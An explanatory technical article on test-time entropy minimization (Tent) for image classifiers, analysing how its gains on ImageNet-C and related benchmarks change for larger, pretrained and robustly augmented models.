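# Does test-time entropy minimization still help strong pretrained and robust image models?

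## How test-time entropy minimization works and how its gain is measured

Test-time entropy minimization adjusts a trained image classifier while it is in use. After each batch of new, unlabeled images, a small optimization step changes some of the classifier's parameters to make its predictions more confident. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, named after "test entropy". Its main experiments used ResNets, a family of convolutional networks whose accuracy falls steeply on noisy, blurred or foggy pictures. Many classifiers in use today handle such pictures better even before adjustment, because their developers made them larger, trained them on far more images or trained them on deliberately altered ones. How much the method still helps these models depends partly on how it works and partly on how improvement is measured.

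### The problem and the setting

Test-time entropy minimization addresses distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Formally, the joint distribution of images x and labels y at test time differs from the one in training. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo et al., 2020) describes a case in Thailand, where classifiers for diabetic retinopathy that had been tuned in the laboratory performed worse when health care providers used them in clinics. According to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), the large majority of methods in this area deal with covariate shift, where the images change but the correct label for a given image does not, as when a bus is photographed in fog.

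Wang and colleagues consider the period before an operator has collected foggy pictures, labeled them and retrained the model. The operator has only the model's parameters and a stream of unlabeled images, but must still produce predictions. The training data may be unavailable for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, or reprocessing it may be impractical. Domain adaptation needs the labeled training data alongside the new images. Test-time training needs the developer to have built a second task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, into the original training run. Tent needs neither and works on any classifier that outputs class probabilities and allows gradients to flow through it, so researchers can try it on almost any strong released model.

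### Tent, step by step

Tent acts on the normalization layers. These layers sit throughout a deep network and keep the numbers passing through it in a steady range. For each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer produces), the layer subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

A standard ResNet uses batch normalization. During training, μ and σ come from all the images in the current batch, and the network stores running averages of them.

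Before adaptation starts, Tent discards those stored averages and freezes every parameter except the γ and β values, which make up less than 1% of the total. It then repeats one cycle for each batch of test images:

1. The batch goes forward through the network. Each normalization layer in turn computes μ and σ from this batch, and the network outputs its class probabilities. These are the predictions that the user receives.
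2. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summing over the classes c, and averages it over the batch.
3. A backward pass gives the gradient of that entropy with respect to γ and β, and one gradient step moves both in the direction that lowers it.
4. The next batch enters the slightly altered network.

The model makes its predictions for each batch before taking a gradient step on it, so only later batches benefit from that step. In their ImageNet experiments, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a learning rate of 0.00025.

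Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. With three classes, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of about 1.03 (using natural logarithms), while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 0.39. The minimum is zero, when the prediction is completely certain, and the maximum for ImageNet's 1,000 classes is about 6.9.

Entropy is computed without the correct label, so it is not obvious that lowering it should reduce errors. The case for doing so is empirical. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions were more often right and that heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. However, the changes in entropy and loss after adaptation were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

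For a single image, the optimizer can also reach zero entropy by putting all the probability on the leading class, even if that class is wrong. Tent makes this less likely by optimizing a small set of shared parameters over a whole batch. The model can still collapse, assigning nearly every image to one or a few classes. When Wang and colleagues updated the full network instead, the result never beat the unadapted model.

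### What the type of normalization changes

On a batch-normalized network, Tent replaces the stored means and variances with those of the test data (statistics recalibration) and takes gradient steps on γ and β. Recalibration doesn't use entropy, and it can account for most of the benefit. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted small images, an unadapted 26-layer ResNet had 40.8% error at the highest severity. Recalibration alone reduced this to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%, so recalibration accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement.

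Group normalization computes μ and σ over groups of channels within one image. Layer normalization computes them over all the features of one image, or of one patch in a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and relates them to each other. Neither uses other images in the batch, so the network stores no averages for Tent to replace, and Tent only takes the gradient step on γ and β. This complicates comparisons between a ResNet with batch normalization and a transformer. If Tent gains 20 points on the ResNet and 3 on the transformer, the transformer may be too robust to need help, or the gap may come from replacing stored averages, which only the ResNet has.

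One weakness of batch statistics is that they depend on which other images are in the batch. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identified three ordinary conditions that distort them: several kinds of shift mixed together, very small batches, and a run of images dominated by a few classes. The extended version, *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that Tent on a batch-normalized ResNet-50 degrades severely once batches fall below eight images. Group- and layer-normalized models were much less sensitive to batch size, but they failed in a different way under severe noise.

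The size of the shift also matters. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) analyzes a simplified choice between keeping a model as it is and re-centering it on the test data. The paper proves that adaptation hurts below a single critical amount of shift and helps above it. It also proves that two deployments can look identical in their unlabeled data but require opposite choices, in which case no rule based on that data can choose reliably.

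### Online and episodic adaptation

Tent normally runs online, so the updated γ and β carry over from one batch to the next. Episodic adaptation instead restores the original parameters after every image or batch. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) makes the same distinction between methods that reuse knowledge from earlier batches and methods that predict each batch independently. Resetting limits the damage from a bad update, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned. Niu and colleagues point out that episodic methods therefore achieve limited results when test images are plentiful.

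Papers use the term "episodic" differently. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) follows the definition above and resets the model after each batch in its experiments. *Tempora* (2026) also calls its evaluation episodic but resets the model only between corruption types, so updates accumulate over all the batches of one type, such as snow. Under the definitions used here, this is online adaptation.

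### The benchmarks and Tent's original result

Most of the evidence comes from variants of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 more for validation.

- ImageNet-C applies 15 artificial corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion), each at five severities, to the validation images; Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019).
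- CIFAR-10-C, from the same work, does this to the test set of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small pictures.
- ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks and colleagues collected for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.
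- ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original collection procedure, and on which accuracy still dropped by 11 to 14 points.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.

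Tent became known for its results on ImageNet-C. In the final version of the paper, from March 2021, a ResNet-50 adapted online had 44.0% error, averaged over all corruptions and severities. Adapting on the whole test set before predicting lowered this to 42.3%. Recalibration alone gave 49.9%. The best single robust-training method in the comparison, which trains on adversarially chosen noise, gave 50.2%, or 47.4% with stylized training images added. Tent's results were state of the art at the time but no longer are. *Tempora* still runs Tent and its successors on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-C, but only at the highest severity.

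In that early comparison, Wang and colleagues compared Tent with robust training but did not test Tent on a robustly trained network. They also saw no improvement on ImageNet-V2, where the images are clean and the shift is subtle. On a hard shift from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### What counts as a strong model

A model can be "strong" because it is larger or because it was trained on more data or with robust augmentation, which deliberately alters training images. AugMix, for instance, chains random simple operations such as shifting an image or reducing its color levels. DeepAugment randomly disturbs the internals of an image-to-image network and passes each image through it.

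These three methods reduced error by different amounts on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 63.9% error for a plain ResNet-50. Tripling the depth, to ResNet-152, lowered the error to 58.7%. Pretraining the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labeled images, lowered it only to 62.8%, while training with both DeepAugment and AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. On ImageNet-C, however, all three methods helped.

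Pretraining also makes the gain from adaptation harder to interpret. The error of ResNeXt-101, a larger network, fell from 57.5% to 24.2% on ImageNet-R after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images. But Instagram has many drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may have differed little from what that model had already seen. If adaptation then gains nothing, the most likely reason is that there was little shift left to adapt to, which wouldn't show that the model copes well with unfamiliar data. Released models also tend to combine changes in size, data and augmentation, so we can't tell from a small gain on one of them which change was responsible.

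### Counting the gain

Many papers summarize ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. For each of the 15 corruptions, one adds up the model's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The mCE is the average of these ratios times 100, so AlexNet scores 100. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had 23.9% error on clean images and an mCE of 76.7. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how difficult each corruption is, but it also makes a one-point drop in error count more on corruptions that AlexNet handled fairly well, such as changes in brightness.

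An mCE is therefore not an error rate and can't be compared directly with Tent's 44.0%, which is a plain average. Some papers, including *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), report both mCE and the plain average. "Relative mCE" measures how far a model falls from its own clean accuracy and is unrelated to adaptation.

For adaptation itself there are two natural measures. The absolute gain is the error before adaptation minus the error after it, in percentage points. The relative gain is the absolute gain divided by the error before adaptation. Invented numbers show how far they can part:

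| Model | Error before | Error after | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 25% |
| Strong | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 25% |

Between the two rows, the absolute gain falls from 20 corrected images per hundred to 5, but adaptation removes the same share of the mistakes. A plot of absolute gain alone against model quality would therefore show the benefit fading. That may be the right plot for an operator, since adaptation takes the same extra computation per image in both cases. But without the relative gain, it isn't evidence that entropy minimization stops working on strong models.

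Wang and colleagues also tested entropy minimization with three less common architectures on CIFAR-100-C. Error fell from 55.3% to 36.7% for one self-attention network and from 48.0% to 29.2% for a variant. The variant started with lower error but gained slightly more in points (18.8 against 18.6) and clearly more in relative terms (39% against 34%). A third network, of a different design, started at 53.3% and gained only 11.6 points. Starting error alone therefore did not determine the size of the gain in these tests, though none of these models was a large pretrained one.

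Relative gains depend on the baseline. The *Tent* paper reports an 18% improvement over recalibration on ImageNet-C, but reducing error from 49.9% to 44.0% is a relative reduction of about 12%, and the figure would differ again if measured from the unadapted network. Sampling error can also obscure small gains. For a test set of 10,000 images, such as ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at up to one percentage point either way. Comparing the two versions of a model image by image reduces this uncertainty, but for a classifier with 20% error, one point is a relative gain of 5%.

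## Why a stronger model might gain less from entropy minimization

A classifier with 10% error can gain at most 10 points, so absolute gains have to shrink as models approach perfect accuracy. It is less clear whether the relative gain should shrink too, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. The argument that it should starts from the fact that a prediction that is already confident produces almost no update.

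### The gradient for a confident prediction

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising the logit of class k raises that class's own probability at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers the probability of every other class i at the rate p_i p_k. Applying the chain rule to H = −Σ p_i log p_i gives

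dH/dz_k = −Σ_i (log p_i + 1) · dp_i/dz_k

The probabilities always sum to one, so their changes cancel and the "+1" drops out. Substituting the two rates leaves −p_k log p_k + p_k Σ_i p_i log p_i. The sum at the end equals −H, so

dH/dz_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

A step against this gradient raises the logit of any class whose probability is above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. For the earlier prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is about 0.36, so only the leading class's logit rises.

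With two classes, the gradient on the leading logit simplifies to −p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the leading probability. Its size changes as follows:

| Leading probability | Entropy | Size of gradient | Share of the value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.178 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.198 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 23% |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 3.5% |

An image predicted with 0.999 confidence therefore has about one twenty-ninth of the effect of an image at 0.9. The gradient is also zero at 0.5, because the model favors neither class. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) puts the gradient's two-class peak at about 0.82. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the peak is at a lower confidence, about 0.57 if the other 999 classes share the remaining probability evenly.

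Tent changes the logits by adjusting γ and β. Each parameter's gradient is a sum over an image's logits, averaged over the batch. Each term in the sum is the gradient for one logit multiplied by how strongly the parameter affects that logit. An image with near-zero logit gradients therefore adds very little to the parameter's gradient, unless its logits are unusually sensitive to that parameter.

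### Confidence and accuracy are different things

If a two-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.999 on 60 images in a batch of 64 and 0.7 on the other four, those four supply nearly two-thirds of the summed gradient sizes. The average gradient size is about a tenth of what it would be if all 64 images were at 0.7. An accurate, confident model would thus take smaller steps, and the images on which it is least reliable would mostly determine their direction. Mummadi and colleagues consider this a flaw in the method because confident predictions are the most trustworthy to learn from.

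The steps aren't always smaller, though. Plain gradient descent moves less when the gradient is small, but the Adam optimizer divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a confident model's parameters could move about as far as an uncertain model's. The few images the confident model is unsure about would still set the direction.

The argument also assumes that accurate models are confident. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the images to which it assigns 0.9. Strong models can be overconfident or underconfident. Suppose two models rank the classes identically on every image, and so are equally accurate, but the second has logits half as large. In a two-class problem, when the first model assigns 0.999 to its leading class, the second assigns 0.969 and has a gradient about 15 times larger (0.103 instead of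 0.007). A strong but underconfident model would therefore still receive sizable updates, and most of them would favor the correct class because its leading class is usually correct. It could gain more than a weaker model that is already confident.

When an overconfident model assigns a probability of 0.999 to a wrong class, the entropy gradient is as small as it would be for a correct prediction with the same confidence. The mistake therefore remains unless updates from other images happen to correct it.

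How much a strong backbone gains depends on how confident it is on the shifted images, which a table of accuracies doesn't show. Its confidence on clean photographs is a poor guide. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, note that networks tend to be overconfident on familiar data and underconfident on unfamiliar data. A large pretrained model could be so confident on ordinary photographs that entropy minimization produces little gradient, and still get a large gradient on very noisy images.

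### Attempts to restore the missing gradient

If vanishing gradients limit Tent, a loss without them should do better. Mummadi and colleagues replaced entropy with a likelihood ratio, which compares the leading class's probability with the combined probability of all the others. In one version, the gradient on the leading logit is −1 at every level of confidence. This loss has no lower bound, so the model must be designed to stop the logits from growing indefinitely. *DomainAdaptor* (2023) identifies a similar problem but softens the predictions instead, dividing the logits by a number called a temperature. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that objectives that keep training the model on confident predictions depend on that confidence being reliable.

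Ma and colleagues looked at why the gradient vanishes. They split entropy into two terms:

H = −Σ p_i z_i + log Σ exp(z_i)

Minimizing the first term pushes up the logits of likely classes, and minimizing the second pushes every logit down in proportion to its probability. For a two-class prediction at 0.999, the upward push on the leading logit is about 1.006 and the downward push is 0.999, which leaves the 0.007 in the table above. At 0.9, the pushes are 1.098 and 0.9, which leaves 0.198. Ma and colleagues call the near-cancellation at high confidence "reward collapse".

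They first tried softening the first term with a temperature. The best temperature rose with the source model's average confidence on the test data, as expected if the vanishing gradient affects confident models most. But finding it required searching on labeled test images, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

Their final method, AdaDEM, needs no such search and makes two changes. It divides each image's loss by the total size of the push from the first term, so images count more equally. It also replaces the second term with a running average of the model's predictions for images assigned to the same class, which counteracts a drift toward a few easy classes. Ma and colleagues tested the changes separately on a ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, adapting to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time at the highest severity.

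| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Tent | 40.0% | 53.1% |
| First term of entropy only | 41.7% | 48.6% |
| Tent with the reweighting only | 43.7% | 54.0% |
| Tent with the class correction only | 44.4% | 58.1% |
| AdaDEM (both changes) | 44.8% | 61.5% |

Reweighting the images added 3.7 points to Tent on the ResNet-50, most of the two changes' combined gain. On the transformer it added only 0.9 points, while the class correction added 5.0. The vanishing gradient was evidently not the main limit on Tent for the transformer, the better of the two models, although reweighting helped more once the class correction was in place. Dropping the second term made the transformer worse, so the downward push also helps.

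These results also complicate the idea that better models gain less. The transformer started with lower error and gained more from Tent, 14.3 points against 8.5. Tent removed 23% of the transformer's errors and 12% of the ResNet-50's. But the ResNet-50's starting accuracy of 31.5% looks too high for an unadapted model, and probably already includes the effect of recalibrated batch statistics. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider et al., 2021) reports an error of 82.0% for an unadapted ResNet-50 at this severity, which is an accuracy of 18%. Measured from there, the ResNet-50 would have gained 22 points and lost 27% of its errors, more than the transformer on both measures.

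Rusak and colleagues also analyzed entropy minimization mathematically, using a linear classifier and two data points. In the entropy formula, they used one temperature for the probabilities outside the logarithm and another for those inside it. They proved that the model avoids a useless solution, in which it is completely undecided about both points, if the temperature inside the logarithm is more than half the one outside. Tent uses a temperature of 1 for both, so it meets this condition.

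This result bears only indirectly on confident models. Its condition does not depend on the starting model's accuracy or confidence, so it gives no reason to expect a strong model to gain less. The result also concerns a model that ends up undecided, whereas models that collapse in practice usually end up predicting a few classes with high confidence.

### What happens to the images inside the network

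If confident, correct predictions contribute little, Tent should work almost as well without them. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *The Entropy Enigma*. They took ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, held some back for evaluation and used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 on the rest for 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out images rose by 12.38 points. When they removed from the adaptation data every image that the model had initially classified correctly, held-out accuracy still rose by 10.50 points.

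The removed images made up 45% of the data, but leaving them out reduced the gain by only about 15%. Accuracy still rose by 7.88 points when Press and colleagues removed every image whose correct label was among the model's top ten guesses. Removing low-entropy images, whether or not the model had classified them correctly, also made little difference.

Vanishing gradients can't be the whole explanation, because predictions on many of the removed images were far from saturated. The correctly classified ones had an average entropy of 1.85, about that of a prediction split evenly among six classes, compared with 2.84 for the full set.

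Press and colleagues looked for the explanation in the embeddings, the vectors that the network computes for each image before the final layer turns them into logits. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on ImageNet-C and two other collections of corrupted images. Because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, they restricted the analysis to 16 classes. They tracked two quantities:

- The silhouette score measures how close each embedding is to its own cluster compared with neighboring clusters. A high score means tight, well-separated groups.
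- The shift distance measures how far the centers of those clusters are from the average embeddings of the classes on clean ImageNet validation images, after matching each center to a class.

Accuracy first rose and then fell. While it rose, the test images formed tighter clusters that stayed close to the embeddings of clean images, and larger increases in the silhouette score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70). Later, the clusters kept tightening but drifted away from the clean embeddings. The final layer had learned its class boundaries around those embeddings, so its decisions became less reliable, and larger increases in shift distance went with larger losses of accuracy (correlation −0.79).

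Press and colleagues found that, because of the late phase, entropy minimization has to be limited on data of ImageNet's scale. Wang and colleagues had earlier argued that entropy needs no such limit, unlike a proxy task such as predicting rotation, because it is computed from the class predictions themselves.

### From well-clustered data to strong backbones

Press and colleagues also counted the images whose predicted class changed between the start and end of adaptation (label flips). They used RDumb, a method related to Tent that skips high-entropy images and restores the original model every 1,000 steps. On data where the ResNet-50 was already accurate, the embeddings were well clustered from the start and few labels flipped, but many flipped where it was inaccurate.

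Accuracy on a set of images can't rise by more points than the percentage of predictions that change, and it rises by less if some correct predictions become wrong. If entropy minimization changes 4% of the predictions, accuracy can rise or fall by at most 4 points.

If a strong backbone also produces well-separated clusters on corrupted images, adaptation should flip few of its labels and gain little. This is an inference from the study, which did not test it directly. The analysis of the two phases used only a ResNet-50 and varied the difficulty of the data. A strong model on hard data may resemble a weak model on easy data, but other differences between the models, such as the type of normalization, may also matter.

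Another experiment gives the inference some indirect support. Press and colleagues fitted a curve for a ResNet-50 that estimates accuracy from flips, with more weight on flips of confident predictions, and applied it to other networks without refitting it. Over ten datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 4.1 points for the ResNet-50 and 6.6 for a ViT-B/16. Fewer flips therefore seem to go with higher accuracy in other architectures too. But the experiment did not compare how much each backbone gained. The relationship also breaks down on CIFAR-10-C, where they saw only zero to five flips per dataset and the method worked less well.

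### The case for a larger gain

The opposing argument is that entropy minimization trains a model on its own predictions, and a better model makes better predictions. If the leading class for an image has a probability of 0.6, the update strengthens that class whether it is right or wrong. If a weak model is right on 40% of such images and a strong one on 70%, the strong model's updates strengthen the correct class more often. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a study on CIFAR-10-C, suggests that entropy minimization implicitly assumes the current predictions are worth building on. Tent's failure on photographed house numbers, where the starting error was already high, fits this view. Rusak and colleagues likewise blame poor initial predictions for failures on some of their hardest images.

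Press and colleagues also offer theoretical support for this side, comparing entropy minimization to a standard clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters. In a simulation, points converged to the correct groups when the initial centers were good. When the centers started slightly off, the points first formed sensible clusters and then settled into groups that mixed the classes. A better backbone might supply better starting positions and so gain more from the same procedure.

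However, their removal experiment weakens the simplest version of this argument. If correct guesses were the main source of guidance, removing all of them should have reduced performance by far more than 1.88 points. A better model may instead help through the overall arrangement of its clusters, which can be useful even for images whose top predicted class is wrong.

Entropy minimization can also harm a model that already predicts well. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) starts a toy example from the best possible classifier for two overlapping groups of points, and minimizing entropy drives it to trivial predictions. The classifier is rightly uncertain about points near the boundary between the groups, and moving the boundary away from them makes it more confident but less accurate. The paper's alternative, which adapts the model to match the entropy levels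 seen on the training distribution, leaves the classifier almost unchanged. A strong image model faces a similar risk on inherently ambiguous photographs, where some of its uncertainty is correct.

### What each argument predicts

The two arguments lead to different expectations as the starting model improves:

| | Little left to sharpen | Better guesses to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | Falls faster than the starting error | Falls no faster than the starting error, and may rise between a weak model and a moderately good one |
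| Relative gain | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Harm | Small in short runs, because few labels flip; in long runs, drift can cost accuracy with little gain to offset it | Mostly affects weak models and very hard data; becomes rarer as models improve |

Suppose adaptation cuts a weak model's error from 60% to 45%, a relative gain of 25%. For a stronger model that starts at 20% error, the same relative gain would be 5 points. The first argument implies a gain smaller than that, and the second implies one at least that large. A gain of 6 points would therefore favor the second argument, even though it is far below the weak model's 15.

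Both arguments could be right at different levels of model accuracy. A very weak model's guesses are too poor to learn from, and a nearly perfect model has almost nothing left to correct, so the relative gain might peak in between. Where it peaks would depend on the test images as well as the model, because a model that is nearly perfect on light fog may be uncertain under heavy noise.

Replacing entropy with a loss that keeps its gradient at high confidence would also test whether saturation limits strong models. If it does, the new loss should help strong models more than weak ones, provided that the strong models' confident predictions are mostly correct. If the new loss helps both equally, any smaller gain that strong models get from entropy minimization probably has another cause.

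## Comparisons of ready-made batch-normalized models

The first tests of adaptation on strong models used publicly available checkpoints. Statistics recalibration had worked well on ordinary ResNets, but in 2020 two teams found no benefit from it on checkpoints pretrained on hundreds of millions of images or more.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) compared three versions of ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-C. Recalibration lowered the mCE of a version trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. The mCE of a second version, with the same architecture but pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6. A larger Instagram version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. They headed these results "Large scale pre-training alleviates the need for adaptation", but wrote in the text only that this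 might be so.

Adaptation still helped models trained with robust augmentation. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix improved from 65.3 to 51.0, about as much as an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.7 to 62.2). One trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix improved from 53.6 to 45.4. All 25 ordinary ImageNet classifiers in the comparison also improved, often by around 10 points, so pretraining on a huge dataset looked like the exception.

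In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) similarly found that recalibration made Noisy Student less accurate on ImageNet-C, although it lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's mCE to about 60. Noisy Student learned partly from 300 million images in JFT, a Google collection, using labels predicted by an earlier network and with noise added during training.

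Nado and colleagues suspect that Noisy Student's stored averages were too useful to discard. JFT probably contains many pictures that resemble corrupted ImageNet images, so its averages may suit the test data better than those of one small batch. They did not test this explanation. Recalibration can also fail without large-scale pretraining. It cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on the clean photographs of ImageNet-V2 from 62.0% to 58.3%, presumably because the stored averages still fitted the data.

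When recalibration fails to help, the stored averages were at least as good as the new ones, but the model may still make many mistakes that could be corrected. The Instagram model, with an mCE of 51.7, still made about half as many errors as AlexNet. Neither team tried a gradient step on γ and β.

### Entropy minimization on the same models

Rusak and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Schneider's, took that step in a study released in 2021 and published in 2022. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation and spatter) that don't count toward the mCE. For most models, they used these four to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs (complete passes through the test images), then kept those settings for the 15 scored corruptions and the other datasets. They scored each model after it had finished its epochs, unlike in Tent's usual online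 setting. Under this protocol, entropy minimization brought the ordinary ResNet-50 to 51.6 mCE, compared with 53.5 for the original Tent.

In the table below, "augmented" means trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix. The ImageNet-C rows give mCE, and the other rows give the error rate in percent.

| Test set and model | Before | After | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet-C** | | | | |
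| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 51.6 | 25.1 | 33% |
| DenseNet-161, ordinary | 66.4 | 47.7 | 18.7 | 28% |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 66.6 | 44.3 | 22.3 | 33% |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 53.6 | 42.6 | 11.0 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7 | 40.8 | 10.9 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, augmented | 44.5 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 20% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 28.3 | 23.0 | 5.3 | 19% |
| **ImageNet-R** | | | | |
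| ResNet-50, ordinary | 63.8 | 56.1 | 7.7 | 12% |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 23.5 | 19.7 | 3.8 | 16% |
| **ImageNet-A** | | | | |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 16.5 | 15.5 | 1.0 | 6% |

All seven models improved on ImageNet-C, including the Instagram model that recalibration had not helped. The stronger models reduced their mCE by about 20%, compared with 28% to 33% for the ordinary ones, and also gained less in points. But the relative gain did not keep falling as the models improved further. EfficientNet-L2 started at roughly half the mCE of the augmented ResNet-50 and reduced it by nearly the same percentage. Its true gain was probably slightly larger than the table shows, because the starting mCE of 28.3 is the originally published figure, and the copy that Rusak and colleagues adapted started at 28.9.

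On ImageNet-R, the stronger model had the larger relative gain, as one would expect if better initial guesses make adaptation more effective. The ImageNet-A result is harder to interpret because one percentage point is only 75 images, and the way the dataset was selected rules out an ordinary ResNet-50 as a comparison.

Rusak and colleagues also tried robust pseudo-labeling, a related method that trains the model on its own top guess with a loss that limits the damage from wrong guesses. On ImageNet-R, it brought error to 17.4% for the strong model, EfficientNet-L2, and 54.1% for the weak one, ResNet-50. These error rates are 12% and 4% lower, in relative terms, than with entropy minimization.

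The new loss has an even smaller gradient than entropy for confident predictions, so the improvement doesn't show that vanishing gradients hold strong models back. If p is the probability of the top guess, the new loss's gradient on that guess's logit has size p^q(1 − p), with q set to 0.8. At 0.999 confidence, that is about 1% of its value at 0.9, compared with 3.5% for two-class entropy. The improvement must come from another property of the loss or from the learning rate, which was ten times higher for EfficientNet-L2 with this method.

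### Separating the entropy step from recalibration

The ResNet and ResNeXt results in the table include the benefit of recalibration. Subtracting the recalibration-only results of Schneider and colleagues gives a rough measure of what the gradient steps added. In the next table, the first percentage in each row is a share of the unadapted mCE, and the second is a share of the mCE after recalibration.

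| Model | Gain from recalibration | Further gain from entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 14.5 points (19%) | 10.6 points (17%) |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 8.2 points (15%) | 2.8 points (6%) |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 9.9 points (15%) | 12.4 points (22%) |
| ResNeXt-101, augmented | 6.5 points (15%) | 2.5 points (7%) |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 0.1 points (0%) | 10.8 points (21%) |

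For the recalibrated Instagram model, Rusak and colleagues measured 51.8 themselves, which would raise its last figure to 11.0 points.

The augmented and Instagram models had similar total gains, but for different reasons. Instagram pretraining removed the benefit of recalibration and left the entropy step about as useful as on the ordinary ResNeXt. Augmentation made the entropy step less useful instead. Recalibration removed 15% of the mCE from both the ordinary and the augmented ResNeXt, but the entropy step then removed 22% from the ordinary model and only 7% from the augmented one.

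EfficientNet-L2 fits the same pattern. Rusak and colleagues kept its stored statistics because they expected no benefit from replacing them, so all of its gain came from gradient steps. That gain is 20% relative to the starting value of 28.9, close to the Instagram model's 21%. But this is weaker evidence about data scale, because Noisy Student training also adds noise and the network is more than five times the size of the ResNeXts.

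One difference in protocol favored the Instagram model. Its tuned setting for entropy minimization used four epochs, while the other two ResNeXts used one. Results on the four tuning corruptions allow a fairer comparison, since Rusak and colleagues listed the mCE after every epoch at the same learning rate:

| ResNeXt-101 version | Recalibrated | After one epoch | After four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
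| Ordinary | 53.6 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
| Instagram | 47.4 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Augmented | 37.4 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

After one epoch, the relative gains were 20% for the ordinary model, 14% for the Instagram model and 5% for the augmented one. Part of the Instagram model's larger gain therefore came from the extra epochs, but it still gained far more than the augmented model after one epoch. It also tolerated a higher learning rate. At ten times the rate, a single epoch raised the ordinary model's mCE to 92.2 and the augmented one's to 46.4, while the Instagram model reached 40.4.

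Batch size is a smaller complication. Schneider and colleagues computed statistics from thousands of images at once, while Rusak and colleagues used at most 128. Smaller batches give slightly worse statistics, so the subtraction probably understates the entropy step's contribution a little.

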